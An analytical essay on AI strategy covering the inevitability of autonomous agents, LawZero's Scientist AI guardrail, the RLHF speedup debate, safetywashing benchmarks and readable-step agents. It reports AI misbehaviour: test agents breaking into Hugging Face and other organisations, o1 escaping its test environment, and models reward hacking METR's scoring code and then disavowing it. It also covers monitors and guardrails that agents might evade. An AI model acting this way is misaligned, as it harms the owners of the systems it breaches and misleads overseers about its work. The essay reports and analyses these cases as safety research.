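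Drago's most general complaint is that the Mechanize thesis can't be falsified. If people do without a technology, a determinist can say that it must not have offered a decisive advantage, or that it will arrive eventually. This is a fair criticism of the historical argument, because Barnett and colleagues give no reliable way to tell in advance which advantages are decisive. It is less fair to their forecast that companies using AI agents will outcompete companies whose employees use AI tools, because that could turn out to be false.

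### Restraint, delay and substitutes

Barnett and colleagues are more persuasive about technologies that have no good substitute. They accept that regulation has held back nuclear power, but they think this was easy because people could burn coal or gas instead. They consider nuclear weapons the true test, since these are so much more powerful than the alternatives that many countries built them despite international opposition. They also note that Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

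Barnett and colleagues expect that attempts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, although they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate it. Human cloning looks like a counterexample, since it has been feasible for about a generation and nobody has developed it. They respond that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a meaningful advantage.

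That concession supports most of the argument for steering. If people could delay the most dangerous agents for even half as long as they have held back cloning, they would have many years to prepare. The record on nuclear weapons is also more mixed than the essay implies. Only nine countries have them, and the world has far fewer warheads than it had in the 1980s. This precedent for delay is hopeful but limited, because a uranium enrichment plant is much easier to find than a copy of a computer program.

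Drago's best reply is that people can create a substitute where none exists, as they did by subsidising solar and other renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels. He wants the same treatment for AI that helps people with a task instead of replacing them. He expects such tools to improve quickly because they have more potential customers than automation, and because companies get feedback sooner from consumers than from large employers. He also thinks the work is urgent, since people who have lost their jobs will have little money for tools that might have kept them employed.

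The comparison with energy is only partly convincing. Solar panels and coal plants produce the same electricity, so a customer has little reason to stay with coal once solar is cheaper. But an employer who buys a tool still has to pay an employee to use it. Tools are a good substitute for agents when a person would want to make the decision anyway, as when a biologist chooses an experiment, but not when the main attraction of an agent is that it works without a person.

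Drago also hopes that talented people will refuse to work on full automation. He says few researchers can advance the leading models. However, the one he describes turned down a billion dollars from Meta, then reportedly took the job for half a billion more. Drago suspects that Mechanize calls its future inevitable partly to recruit people like this, and Mechanize's essay does end with an appeal for software engineers. Drago also has a commercial interest, because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building the kind of AI he recommends.

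History therefore gives decent support to the claim that somebody will eventually build highly autonomous agents, but much weaker support to the claim that nobody can influence when they arrive or what arrives before them. *Water Above the Ocean* compares how countries left the British Empire and argues that all of them would have become independent sooner or later. But Canada and Australia separated slowly and peacefully, while India's separation displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Similarly, even if agents are certain to arrive, it could matter a great deal whether they arrive before or after reliable ways of checking what they do.

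### Why tools tend to become agents

Even if the order of development isn't fixed, strong market demand for agents may make it very hard to change. Barnett and colleagues compare a vacuum cleaner, which still requires somebody in the room, with robots that work alone, which would let a company clean a thousand rooms at once without employing any cleaners.

Gwern had already made this argument in more detail in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, in response to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and shows it to a driver who is free to ignore it. An agent would also drive there. Karnofsky thought programmers could build AI that stops after the calculation and so get most of the usefulness with much less of the danger.

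Gwern's economic objection is that people are slow. If a person's approval takes half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. In general, if the human part takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast.

The pressure to remove the person who checks an AI system's work grows as AI improves. Suppose the system takes 50 minutes to do a task and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Skipping the check makes the task 1.2 times as fast. If the system becomes ten times as fast, the task takes 15 minutes with the check and 5 without it, so skipping the check makes it three times as fast.

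The check may also become less useful. In "advanced chess", people play with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders, but later players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is an easy case for automation, though, because the rules determine who won and a bad move hurts nobody else. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in some places.

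Gwern's other objection is that agents will be more intelligent as well as faster. A system that can choose which data to study next learns more efficiently than one that takes whatever it is given, just as a medical trial can finish sooner if its organisers adjust it as early results come in. An agent can also do everything a tool can do, by answering questions and taking no other action. So, given enough data to learn when acting helps, the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool.

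That argument is about performance and doesn't address safety. Many of Gwern's examples also involve choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine most closely. A system can make these choices without being able to send an email or spend money. The argument gives good reason to expect tools to become more flexible internally, but it doesn't show that they need free access to the outside world to be intelligent.

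Still, companies have mostly behaved as Gwern predicted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes the push toward agents to business sense and customer demand. It also argues that developers probably can't keep a system tool-like just by wanting to, because training a system to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

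### Agents in other people's computers

Much more serious cases of this kind came to light in 2026. OpenAI found that agents it was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Nobody had authorised the agents to enter these systems. LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, now cites serious real-world incidents as one reason it thinks companies are building AI dangerously.

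The agents were taking tests of their ability to attack computers, so the incidents aren't evidence of how often an agent doing office work would break into anything. But they show that autonomy carries direct risk even without a malicious user, since a system that could only answer questions would have needed a person to carry out the attack. The developers had expected the tests to stay within limits, and two of the most experienced companies in the field failed to enforce those limits.

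### A predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who leads LawZero, thinks researchers can build a highly intelligent system that isn't an agent. According to LawZero's launch statement, he began this research in 2023 after seeing how quickly private laboratories were advancing toward general AI.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and the ability to affect the world. They believe that removing any one of these would prevent most of the ways people could lose control. A narrow system such as AlphaFold has limited intelligence outside its subject. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have broad intelligence but no goals, and it could only report probabilities.

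Scientist AI would have two parts. A world model would generate theories that might explain the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. An inference machine would then use those theories to estimate the probability that a possible answer to a question is correct. A doctor might ask how likely a new drug is to damage a patient's liver and get an estimate of 4%, with the reasoning behind it.

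Ordinary language models start by learning to continue human text, so they can pick up the motives and deceptions of the people who wrote it. For Scientist AI, developers would first relabel the text. If a company claims in a brochure that a drug is safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim, which is true whether or not the drug is safe. The system would then consider possible explanations for the claim, such as that the drug is safe or that the company wants to sell more of it.

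Developers would also never reward Scientist AI for anything that happens after it gives an answer. A forecast that a bank will fail, for example, could cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. If training rewarded such forecasts for coming true, the system could learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. Scientist AI would learn only from a fixed dataset and carry no memory from one question to the next.

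Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. They consider harms that would require a whole pattern of false answers, such as repeatedly assuring a safety check that the steps of a destructive plan are harmless. In simplified form, the argument sorts all the possible predictors into groups according to how well they meet the training objective. Let *R* be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training begins, and let *C* be the most by which training can multiply that fraction. Then:

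probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To take invented numbers, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because there are vastly more ways to be wrong at random than to be wrong in a coordinated way. They expect *C* to be modest because training does not reward a predictor for the harm it causes. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a real system. The paper sets requirements for relabelling the text but gives no finished method, and it does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or agents built around the predictor.

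Building such an agent would be fairly easy. Somebody could write a program that asks Scientist AI which action would best achieve a goal, carries out that action, adds the result to the next question and repeats. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger in their 2025 paper and also warn that people could ask the system to help design weapons. They propose using another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, but acknowledge that technical safeguards won't be enough without security and laws. A thief who copied the model could run it without the screening.

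The same paper describes three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists form hypotheses and design experiments, helping researchers find safer ways to build more advanced AI, and acting as a guardrail for agents. The guardrail would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and block the action if the probability is too high. Bengio and colleagues think the guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent, which might otherwise find a way around it. This is demanding, because Scientist AI would have to keep up with the agents that companies are building.

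LawZero is some way from meeting it. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI. In late November, LawZero's research page listed theoretical papers and an experiment on existing language models, but no released version of Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to their existing models, and it may later build a completely new model to compete with ChatGPT or Claude.

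Starting with a guardrail is sensible, but the first version may lack much of the safety that makes the full proposal attractive. The 2025 plan was to build it by further training an existing leading model. That model would already have learned by imitating people, which is one of the problems Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to avoid.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also says the organisation is now researching how to extend the predictor into agentic systems. Any actions would go through separate code that people can inspect, with a guardrail to stop risky ones. This is probably safer than training an agent directly, but the plan supports Gwern's view that even people who set out to build a tool will find reasons to make it act.

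### What a preference for tools could achieve

Agents probably offer the larger near-term benefit, because they can do work that nobody is available to do. Drago's reply pointed out that tools were already useful while agents were still unreliable, but agents have improved a lot since then. It is less clear who will benefit from them. Drago quotes an earlier article in which Barnett put the chance that wages will fall below subsistence level at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. Mechanize argues that government support, investments and charity could still give most people a good life. Tools that make workers more productive would leave them less dependent on these other sources of income.

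Agents also carry more direct risk, as the break-ins showed. Tools are safer mainly because a person has to act on their answers, and that protection weakens when the person approves everything without reading it.

But general-purpose tools are a poor way to delay agents, because progress on them spills over heavily into agents. A model that gives better advice on planning a project can also plan its own actions better once somebody connects it to a program that carries out its suggestions. Connecting it takes much less time than training it, so building the tool 100 days sooner could bring a similarly capable agent forward by almost as much. Narrow tools such as AlphaFold have much less spillover.

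*LLMs as a planning overhang* raises the possibility that favouring tools could be harmful. If people are going to build agents anyway, the post suggests, it may be better to have them early, while the planning tools available to them are still weak. Otherwise the first powerful agents could gain a lot of planning ability all at once. This is a serious objection to perfecting tools for years while banning agents, especially if the ban might suddenly fail. It matters less now because companies have been turning their models into agents as they develop them, so less unused ability builds up.

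If one company refuses to sell agents, the effect is small because customers can go to its competitors. Governments and large customers have more influence because they can decide which systems an agent may enter and which actions need a person's approval, and apply these limits to every supplier. The limits could keep agents out of the most dangerous settings until better safeguards exist, though they wouldn't stop agents from improving.

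Extra money would probably make more difference if spent on guardrails than on general-purpose tools, since companies already have strong commercial reasons to improve the tools. A guardrail as capable as Scientist AI would also create a risk, because anyone who obtained its predictor could build an agent around it. LawZero could reduce this risk by keeping the predictor's weights private and letting outside companies ask only whether a proposed action is safe.

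## Training from human feedback

LawZero wants to build a predictor for safety, but somebody could turn it into a capable agent. Something similar has already happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers that people prefer. Some of the researchers who developed it at OpenAI hoped it would lead to ways of controlling advanced AI. The company then used it to train ChatGPT, and people concerned about AI safety have argued ever since about whether the research did more good than harm.

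### Comparisons, scores and practice

A language model learns a great deal from continuing internet text, but it doesn't learn to do what people ask. When researchers asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, it produced more requests for stories. This is a reasonable guess about what comes next on a web page, since a page with one writing exercise may well have others.

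Researchers used RLHF in 2017 to train programs that play Atari games and simulated robots, and later models that summarise text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a much wider range of requests in three steps.

1. People demonstrate good answers. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write them and trained GPT-3 to imitate the results, using about 13,000 requests.
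2. People compare answers. For each of about 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers produced by models. The researchers used the rankings to train a separate *reward model*, which gives any answer a score.
3. The language model practises. It answers requests from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers.

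The reward model learns from pairs, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 of them. If it gives two answers the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, then its estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the first is:

P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the contractors' choices as well as possible.

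The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a language model that pursues high scores too hard may find answers that score well but that people would dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore trained the language model on a combination of three things:

score − *β* × (drift from the model trained in step 1) + *γ* × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The number *β* sets the penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model, and *γ* sets how much the model keeps training on its original task to avoid losing earlier abilities.

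### InstructGPT against GPT-3

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. Contractors compared their answers with other models' answers to requests from customers whose data the researchers had not used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, although both had 175 billion parameters. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples of how to follow instructions, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3.

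These gains took little extra computing. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion calculations a second), while training GPT-3 had taken 3,640. For OpenAI's customers, this further training, which added less than 2% to the computing, helped more than making the model a hundred times larger.

The effects on safety were mixed. In tasks such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but was much more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Ouyang and colleagues say that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they usually follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. The researchers had prioritised helpfulness to the user during training, but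 they point out that the same method can teach a model to refuse.

The "human preferences" used to train InstructGPT also came from a small group of contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced none of the training data, liked InstructGPT about as much, which suggests that the model had learned more than the first group's quirks.

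### Who sped up what

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Critics of the research think RLHF was a major reason for this success. On their account, earlier chatbots had failed because companies couldn't stop them from saying embarrassing things, and RLHF solved that problem. ChatGPT's popularity then drew Google and Microsoft into a race and brought a lot of investment into AI. Few other laboratories had set up RLHF at that point, so the critics doubt that the same thing would have happened soon anyway.

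Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, defended the research in 2023. He argued that the commercial gain would have come anyway. He thought training on good examples of conversation would have worked nearly as well, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and built on a model whose abilities the public hadn't yet noticed. He expected that somebody would have made the public aware of those abilities sooner or later. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang, because people would have gone on underestimating the models.

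The InstructGPT experiment gives some evidence on whether imitation was nearly as good as RLHF. About 73% of the time, contractors preferred the full-sized RLHF model to the model that had only been through step 1. This clear advantage counts somewhat against Christiano. But a preference rate doesn't show how much better the answers were, or how many customers would have gone without a chatbot if only the step 1 model had been available.

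Both sides also discussed Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in early 2023. Some outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and one critic concluded that imitation alone could not produce a sellable product. Others replied that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that better imitation-trained models did not, which suggested poor training data. It could also search the web, which gave users an extra way to manipulate it. The case is weak evidence for either side because the chatbot differed from other models in several ways and its training method was only a guess.

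The two sides' estimates differ less than the tone of their dispute suggests. One of the most forceful critics estimated that ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by 8 to 16 weeks and that RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at perhaps 1 to 4 weeks, and guessed that all his work at OpenAI had sped up advanced AI by a few days. These are informal guesses, but they suggest that the harm was a speedup of between a few days and a few months.

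Nobody can check these claims, because they depend on what would have happened if OpenAI's safety researchers had worked on something else. We know what contractors preferred, what the training cost and roughly how many people used ChatGPT, but we can't observe when another laboratory would have adopted RLHF, whether a ChatGPT trained by imitation would have been as popular, or how much of the investment would have arrived a few months later with GPT-4.

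Christiano also defends RLHF as something researchers needed before they could attempt harder alignment problems. These include training models on work that is harder for people to judge than a short story, such as a plan that only an expert would understand. One proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, who rewards the more convincing one. Like RLHF, this trains a model on a small amount of expensive human judgement. Christiano says that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so they took little interest in what would go wrong once it worked.

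This is plausible, but in the discussion that followed, Christiano conceded that he had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results with fairly small models, and that he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in size. The head start was worth less than he had hoped because much of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models, which companies were going to build for their own reasons.

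Critics also replied, much as one can to Mechanize, that if RLHF was coming anyway, developing it early can't have done much good. Christiano answered that doing something sooner still matters, and that its benefits have to be weighed against its downsides. He is right, but both then have to be estimated from the same speedup of a few weeks or months.

### The balance between safety and capability

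In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) offer a way to judge such research without first determining what others would have done. They ask researchers to report how much a method improves a measure of safety and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks. A method counts as safety progress if it improves the balance between the two. They advise more cautious researchers to look for methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

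They need this test because work on safety and work on capabilities can each advance the other. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before being trained for a particular task, was meant to make models more accurate, but it also made them more robust to unusual inputs. An agent that understands the world better can accomplish more and is also less likely to cause damage by accident. Conversely, a researcher who tries to make a model truthful may only make it more knowledgeable. Hendrycks and Mazeika would rather such researchers worked on honesty, or on calibration, which means that a model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure.

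They give training on human preferences as another example of safety work that can also improve capabilities. People prefer intelligent assistants, so a model that learns to satisfy them over a wide range of tasks may become more intelligent. They recommend training on lasting human values, such as friendship and knowledge, instead of on what customers want from a summary or a piece of code.

InstructGPT doesn't fit this account very well. RLHF initially made GPT-3 worse on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an *alignment tax*. Adding training on ordinary text removed much of the loss, and the model even overtook GPT-3 on one test of common sense, but it remained behind on others. If Hendrycks and Mazeika had judged RLHF by those scores, they might have concluded that its spillover was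 close to zero. But the critics' main complaint was that RLHF made existing abilities much easier to sell, which accuracy tests can't measure.

Christiano would also object to avoiding work on general capabilities, since he thinks some alignment problems only become visible in systems that work reasonably well. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems don't require better models, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to develop the capabilities they need. Christiano's experience with debate supports the second point, since the larger models came anyway.

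### Safety scores that follow general ability

Hendrycks and Mazeika later worked with a larger team on *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which tested how closely scores on many safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) were related to general ability. The team began with twelve benchmarks of ordinary capability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores of 26 chat models in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of columns that varied most from model to model. It captured about 71% of the variation in the table, and each model's value on it became its capability score.

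Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The correlation ranges from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse order. Because they arranged every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe in that respect.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
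|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| TAP | Resists automated attempts to get round its safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
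| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, QuALITY, which researchers have used to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, is a capability test. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated closely with general ability. A company could therefore train a larger model and present the rise in its "safety" scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

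How people measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. The Brier score adds the error in a model's stated confidence to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right. A model can therefore improve its Brier score by becoming more accurate, even if its stated confidence is no better calibrated.

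Ren and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, but newer work also finds that scores on different benchmarks are correlated. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that a single dimension approximates the results of 39 benchmarks well. It nicknames the main remaining pattern "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a benchmark in a different category nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another in the same category.

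Researchers disagree about whether one dimension is enough to describe a model's abilities. Some have found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in combined scores, which makes small differences in rank hard to interpret.

### Why correlation is weak evidence of spillover

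Spillover is the effect that improving one ability has on a model's other abilities. These results compare different models, so they don't prove that every improvement spills over to every other ability. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren of different ages because older children have more of both, but learning new words doesn't make a child taller.

Computing power has much the same effect as age. Developers who spend more on training usually get a model that is better at nearly everything, and Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had much higher capability scores. Epoch AI also warns that comparing results across many years inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

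*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) treats 39 models as if they were people taking 14 tests, and compares claims about general AI with the psychologist Charles Spearman's *g*, a factor that describes how mental abilities correlate. Krakauer notes that "general intelligence" in Spearman's tradition refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. Such correlations can't show which abilities would improve if a teacher or an AI developer worked on only one.

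To measure spillover, researchers need to train a copy of a model on one skill and test both versions on everything else, as some have done with narrow training. InstructGPT came fairly close to this design, since it started from the same model as GPT-3. Feedback almost entirely in English also helped it follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, so some spillover occurred, but its scores on several other tests fell. Although MT-Bench shows that people's preferences for answers track capability closely across models, training GPT-3 on people's preferences didn't make it better at everything.

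Developers can also deliberately weaken a correlation between capabilities. Ordinary chat models with more general ability tend to have more knowledge useful for biological weapons, but this strong correlation arises when developers make no effort to separate the two. O'Brien and colleagues removed much of the weapons-related knowledge by filtering the training data, and they observed no loss in unrelated abilities.

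### What the head start was worth

RLHF greatly benefited almost everyone who uses language models in the near term, because people could ask for what they wanted. It also gave developers a practical way to teach models to refuse dangerous requests, although InstructGPT made little use of this.

The direct risk of training from human feedback comes mainly from the reward model, which is trained on human judgements and so favours answers that look good to people, including ones with mistakes they fail to notice. Good behaviour in ordinary conversation may also lead companies to use a model where a rare failure would be serious. A bank that would never let an insulting chatbot deal with its customers might give a polite one access to their accounts. Christiano doubts that leaving chatbots rude would have pushed anyone to look for deeper faults, since companies would have found another quick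 fix. He is probably right about that, but a polite chatbot can still do more damage because companies may give it more access.

RLHF seems to have advanced AI capabilities modestly through the technique itself and much more through its commercial success. It turned abilities that GPT-3 already had into something millions of people wanted, and the resulting money paid for better models of every kind. This is a serious problem for anyone hoping to steer AI progress by choosing research topics, because almost any safety work that makes AI more dependable will also make it easier to sell.

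The early research probably brought RLHF into use only months sooner. RLHF cost little and customers strongly preferred the results, so companies that wanted to sell language models had strong reason to try it. Because the head start was so short and the follow-up methods were not ready for several years, the early research looks neither disastrous nor especially valuable for safety.

Funders today have an easier decision, because companies will pay to make assistants more agreeable without outside funding. Christiano himself says that improving RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research. He would rather see work on failures too rare to show up in training, on questions where human judges can't easily tell right answers from wrong ones, and on small laboratory examples of models that deceive their trainers. Some of this work would also make AI more useful, since it would lead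 to better answers to hard questions. But customers are less likely to notice whether a company has done it, so outside funding is more likely to change when it gets done.

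## Agents built from readable steps

A few months after defending his work on RLHF, Christiano made a similar argument about agents. Programmers can build an agent by having a language model split a job into small tasks and write each result in ordinary words. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano claimed that this is an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, and that speeding it up might do no harm on balance. He was writing in support of ARC Evals, which later became the testing organisation METR. He wanted it to publish more of what it learned about agents, even if companies used some of the information to improve their own.

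### Why readable steps might be safer

Suppose an agent has to organise a conference. Its language model might list possible venues, compare their prices, and then draft an email to the cheapest one. A person can read the text that passes from each step to the next. AutoGPT, a popular program in 2023, worked roughly like this. The alternative is end-to-end training, in which developers train a model on whole jobs, reward it for good results and let it work out how to get them.

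Christiano thought agents with readable steps would be safer than end-to-end systems of the same ability. At every step the language model does roughly what it expects a person would approve of, so it would probably avoid a plan that people would find unacceptable. Developers also don't have to turn the goal into something they can measure, which reduces the danger of reward hacking, or earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives a harmless example. An OpenAI reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, and several models became fixated on them.

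He also argued that a well-designed agent can reach a given level of ability with a weaker language model. He thinks a model is less likely to deceive its trainers if it is simpler and people designed the connections between its parts instead of leaving them to training. Dividing the work also makes it easier to tell what the agent is doing and gives people more places to intervene.

These are good reasons as long as the important thinking happens in the text. If the language model can plan the whole conference within a single step, people learn much less by reading what passes between the steps.

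Christiano was also more cautious about acting on the argument than his claim suggests. He guessed that faster progress on these agents would be good overall, but he was ambivalent because successful agents would attract investment to AI of every kind and leave less time to prepare. He strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, because companies were already looking for the same improvements and a safety researcher who joined in would add very little.

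### What a day now might buy later

Christiano's case rested partly on the risk of an overhang. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, he argued, a small investment later could suddenly make AI much more capable. Making the easy improvements early would leave fewer to make in a hurry. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and he was sympathetic to estimates between 0 and 0.9 of a day.

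He also expected a day to be worth more once AI systems are very powerful, because researchers could then study failures in systems much like the ones they worry about. He thought a day at that point would probably be worth twice as much for technical research as a day in 2023. He expected the difference to be larger for policy, because governments respond mainly to what AI can already do.

Let *b* be the number of days that come back later, and let *v* be the value of a later day, measured in present days. Speeding up by one day then has a net value of:

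*b* × *v* − 1

The trade pays if *b* × *v* is more than 1, so a later day has to be worth more than 1/*b* present days.

| Days given back (*b*) | A later day must be worth more than | Net value if a later day is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no value is enough | −1 |
| 0.25 | 4 present days | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 present days | 0 |
| 0.9 | about 1.1 present days | +0.8 |

With Christiano's guesses for technical research, the trade breaks even, which fits his ambivalence. If policy makes a later day worth four present days, the trade gains one day. The calculation leaves out any extra safety from readable steps, which he counted separately.

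The number of days given back also depends on how neglected a field is. Christiano pointed out that *b* must average zero across all kinds of AI progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings everything one day closer. He expected *b* to be positive in fields with little investment and negative in crowded ones. Agents may have been neglected in 2023, but the leading companies have since made them a main product, so the same calculation today would start from a much lower *b*. If *b* is zero or less, the trade isn't worthwhile, no matter how valuable a later day is.

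*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) had already challenged this kind of reasoning in Christiano's defense of RLHF. It argues that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. Capabilities work can bring researchers money and prestige, which gives them a motive to believe arguments for it, and any group can go ahead without asking the others. For these reasons, the essay concludes that the case for acceleration should be overwhelming before anyone acts on it.

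One of its examples is step-by-step prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking a language model to reason in writing first. According to the essay, this was known for a few years mainly to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game. Once the technique became public, companies began training models to use it, so the essay concludes that the delay had greatly slowed progress. Christiano instead says that several people discovered the technique independently within two months of GPT-3's release, and that it spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the technique didn't yet work well. The repeated discoveries suggest that nobody could have kept it secret for long, but the delay before companies trained models to use it suggests that publicity can still affect timing.

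The essay is less convincing when it argues that a small speed-up compounds into a large one. A reader commented that under steady exponential growth, the time gained stays the same. Suppose AI ability doubles every year and a discovery raises it by 10% overnight, a gain that would otherwise have taken about 50 days. Ten years later, AI is still only 50 days ahead of where it would have been.

The demand for better evidence is harder to dismiss. Nobody has measured *b*, and Christiano's range for it includes values at which the trade can't be worthwhile and values at which it easily is. Both Christiano and the essay therefore oppose deliberately speeding up agents on the strength of this argument. They differ over accidental speed-ups. Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about AI capabilities does five to ten times as much good as harm.

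### From prompts to reinforcement learning

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disputed that agents would stay readable. He thought the fastest way to build capable agents was to train them end to end on complicated tasks, and that the results would be among the hardest kinds of AI to check or align. He saw little evidence that splitting jobs into readable pieces helped, since AutoGPT didn't really work. He also expected models' written reasoning to become a less faithful record of their thinking as they learned to do more of it internally. Christiano expected the advantage of reasoning in text to keep growing, and offered to bet on it. He thought end-to-end training would add at most a little, probably less than RLHF had.

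Developers eventually combined the two approaches. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes how step-by-step prompting led to reasoning models, which are trained to write a long *chain of thought* before answering or acting. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so the model can learn any way of reasoning that leads to good answers.

Habryka was therefore right about the training method, and Christiano was right that models would do much better when they reasoned in text. The text stayed mostly readable for a while because the models had first learned to write from people.

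Christiano's least accurate forecast was that agents might become as useful as people before anyone saw a serious case of reward hacking. By mid-2025, leading models were exploiting bugs in METR's scoring code to get impossibly high scores, according to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The models showed they knew users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. Asking models not to cheat doesn't always help. MIRI lists one test in which the reward hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt and 95% with a prompt that asked for only the methods the designer probably intended.

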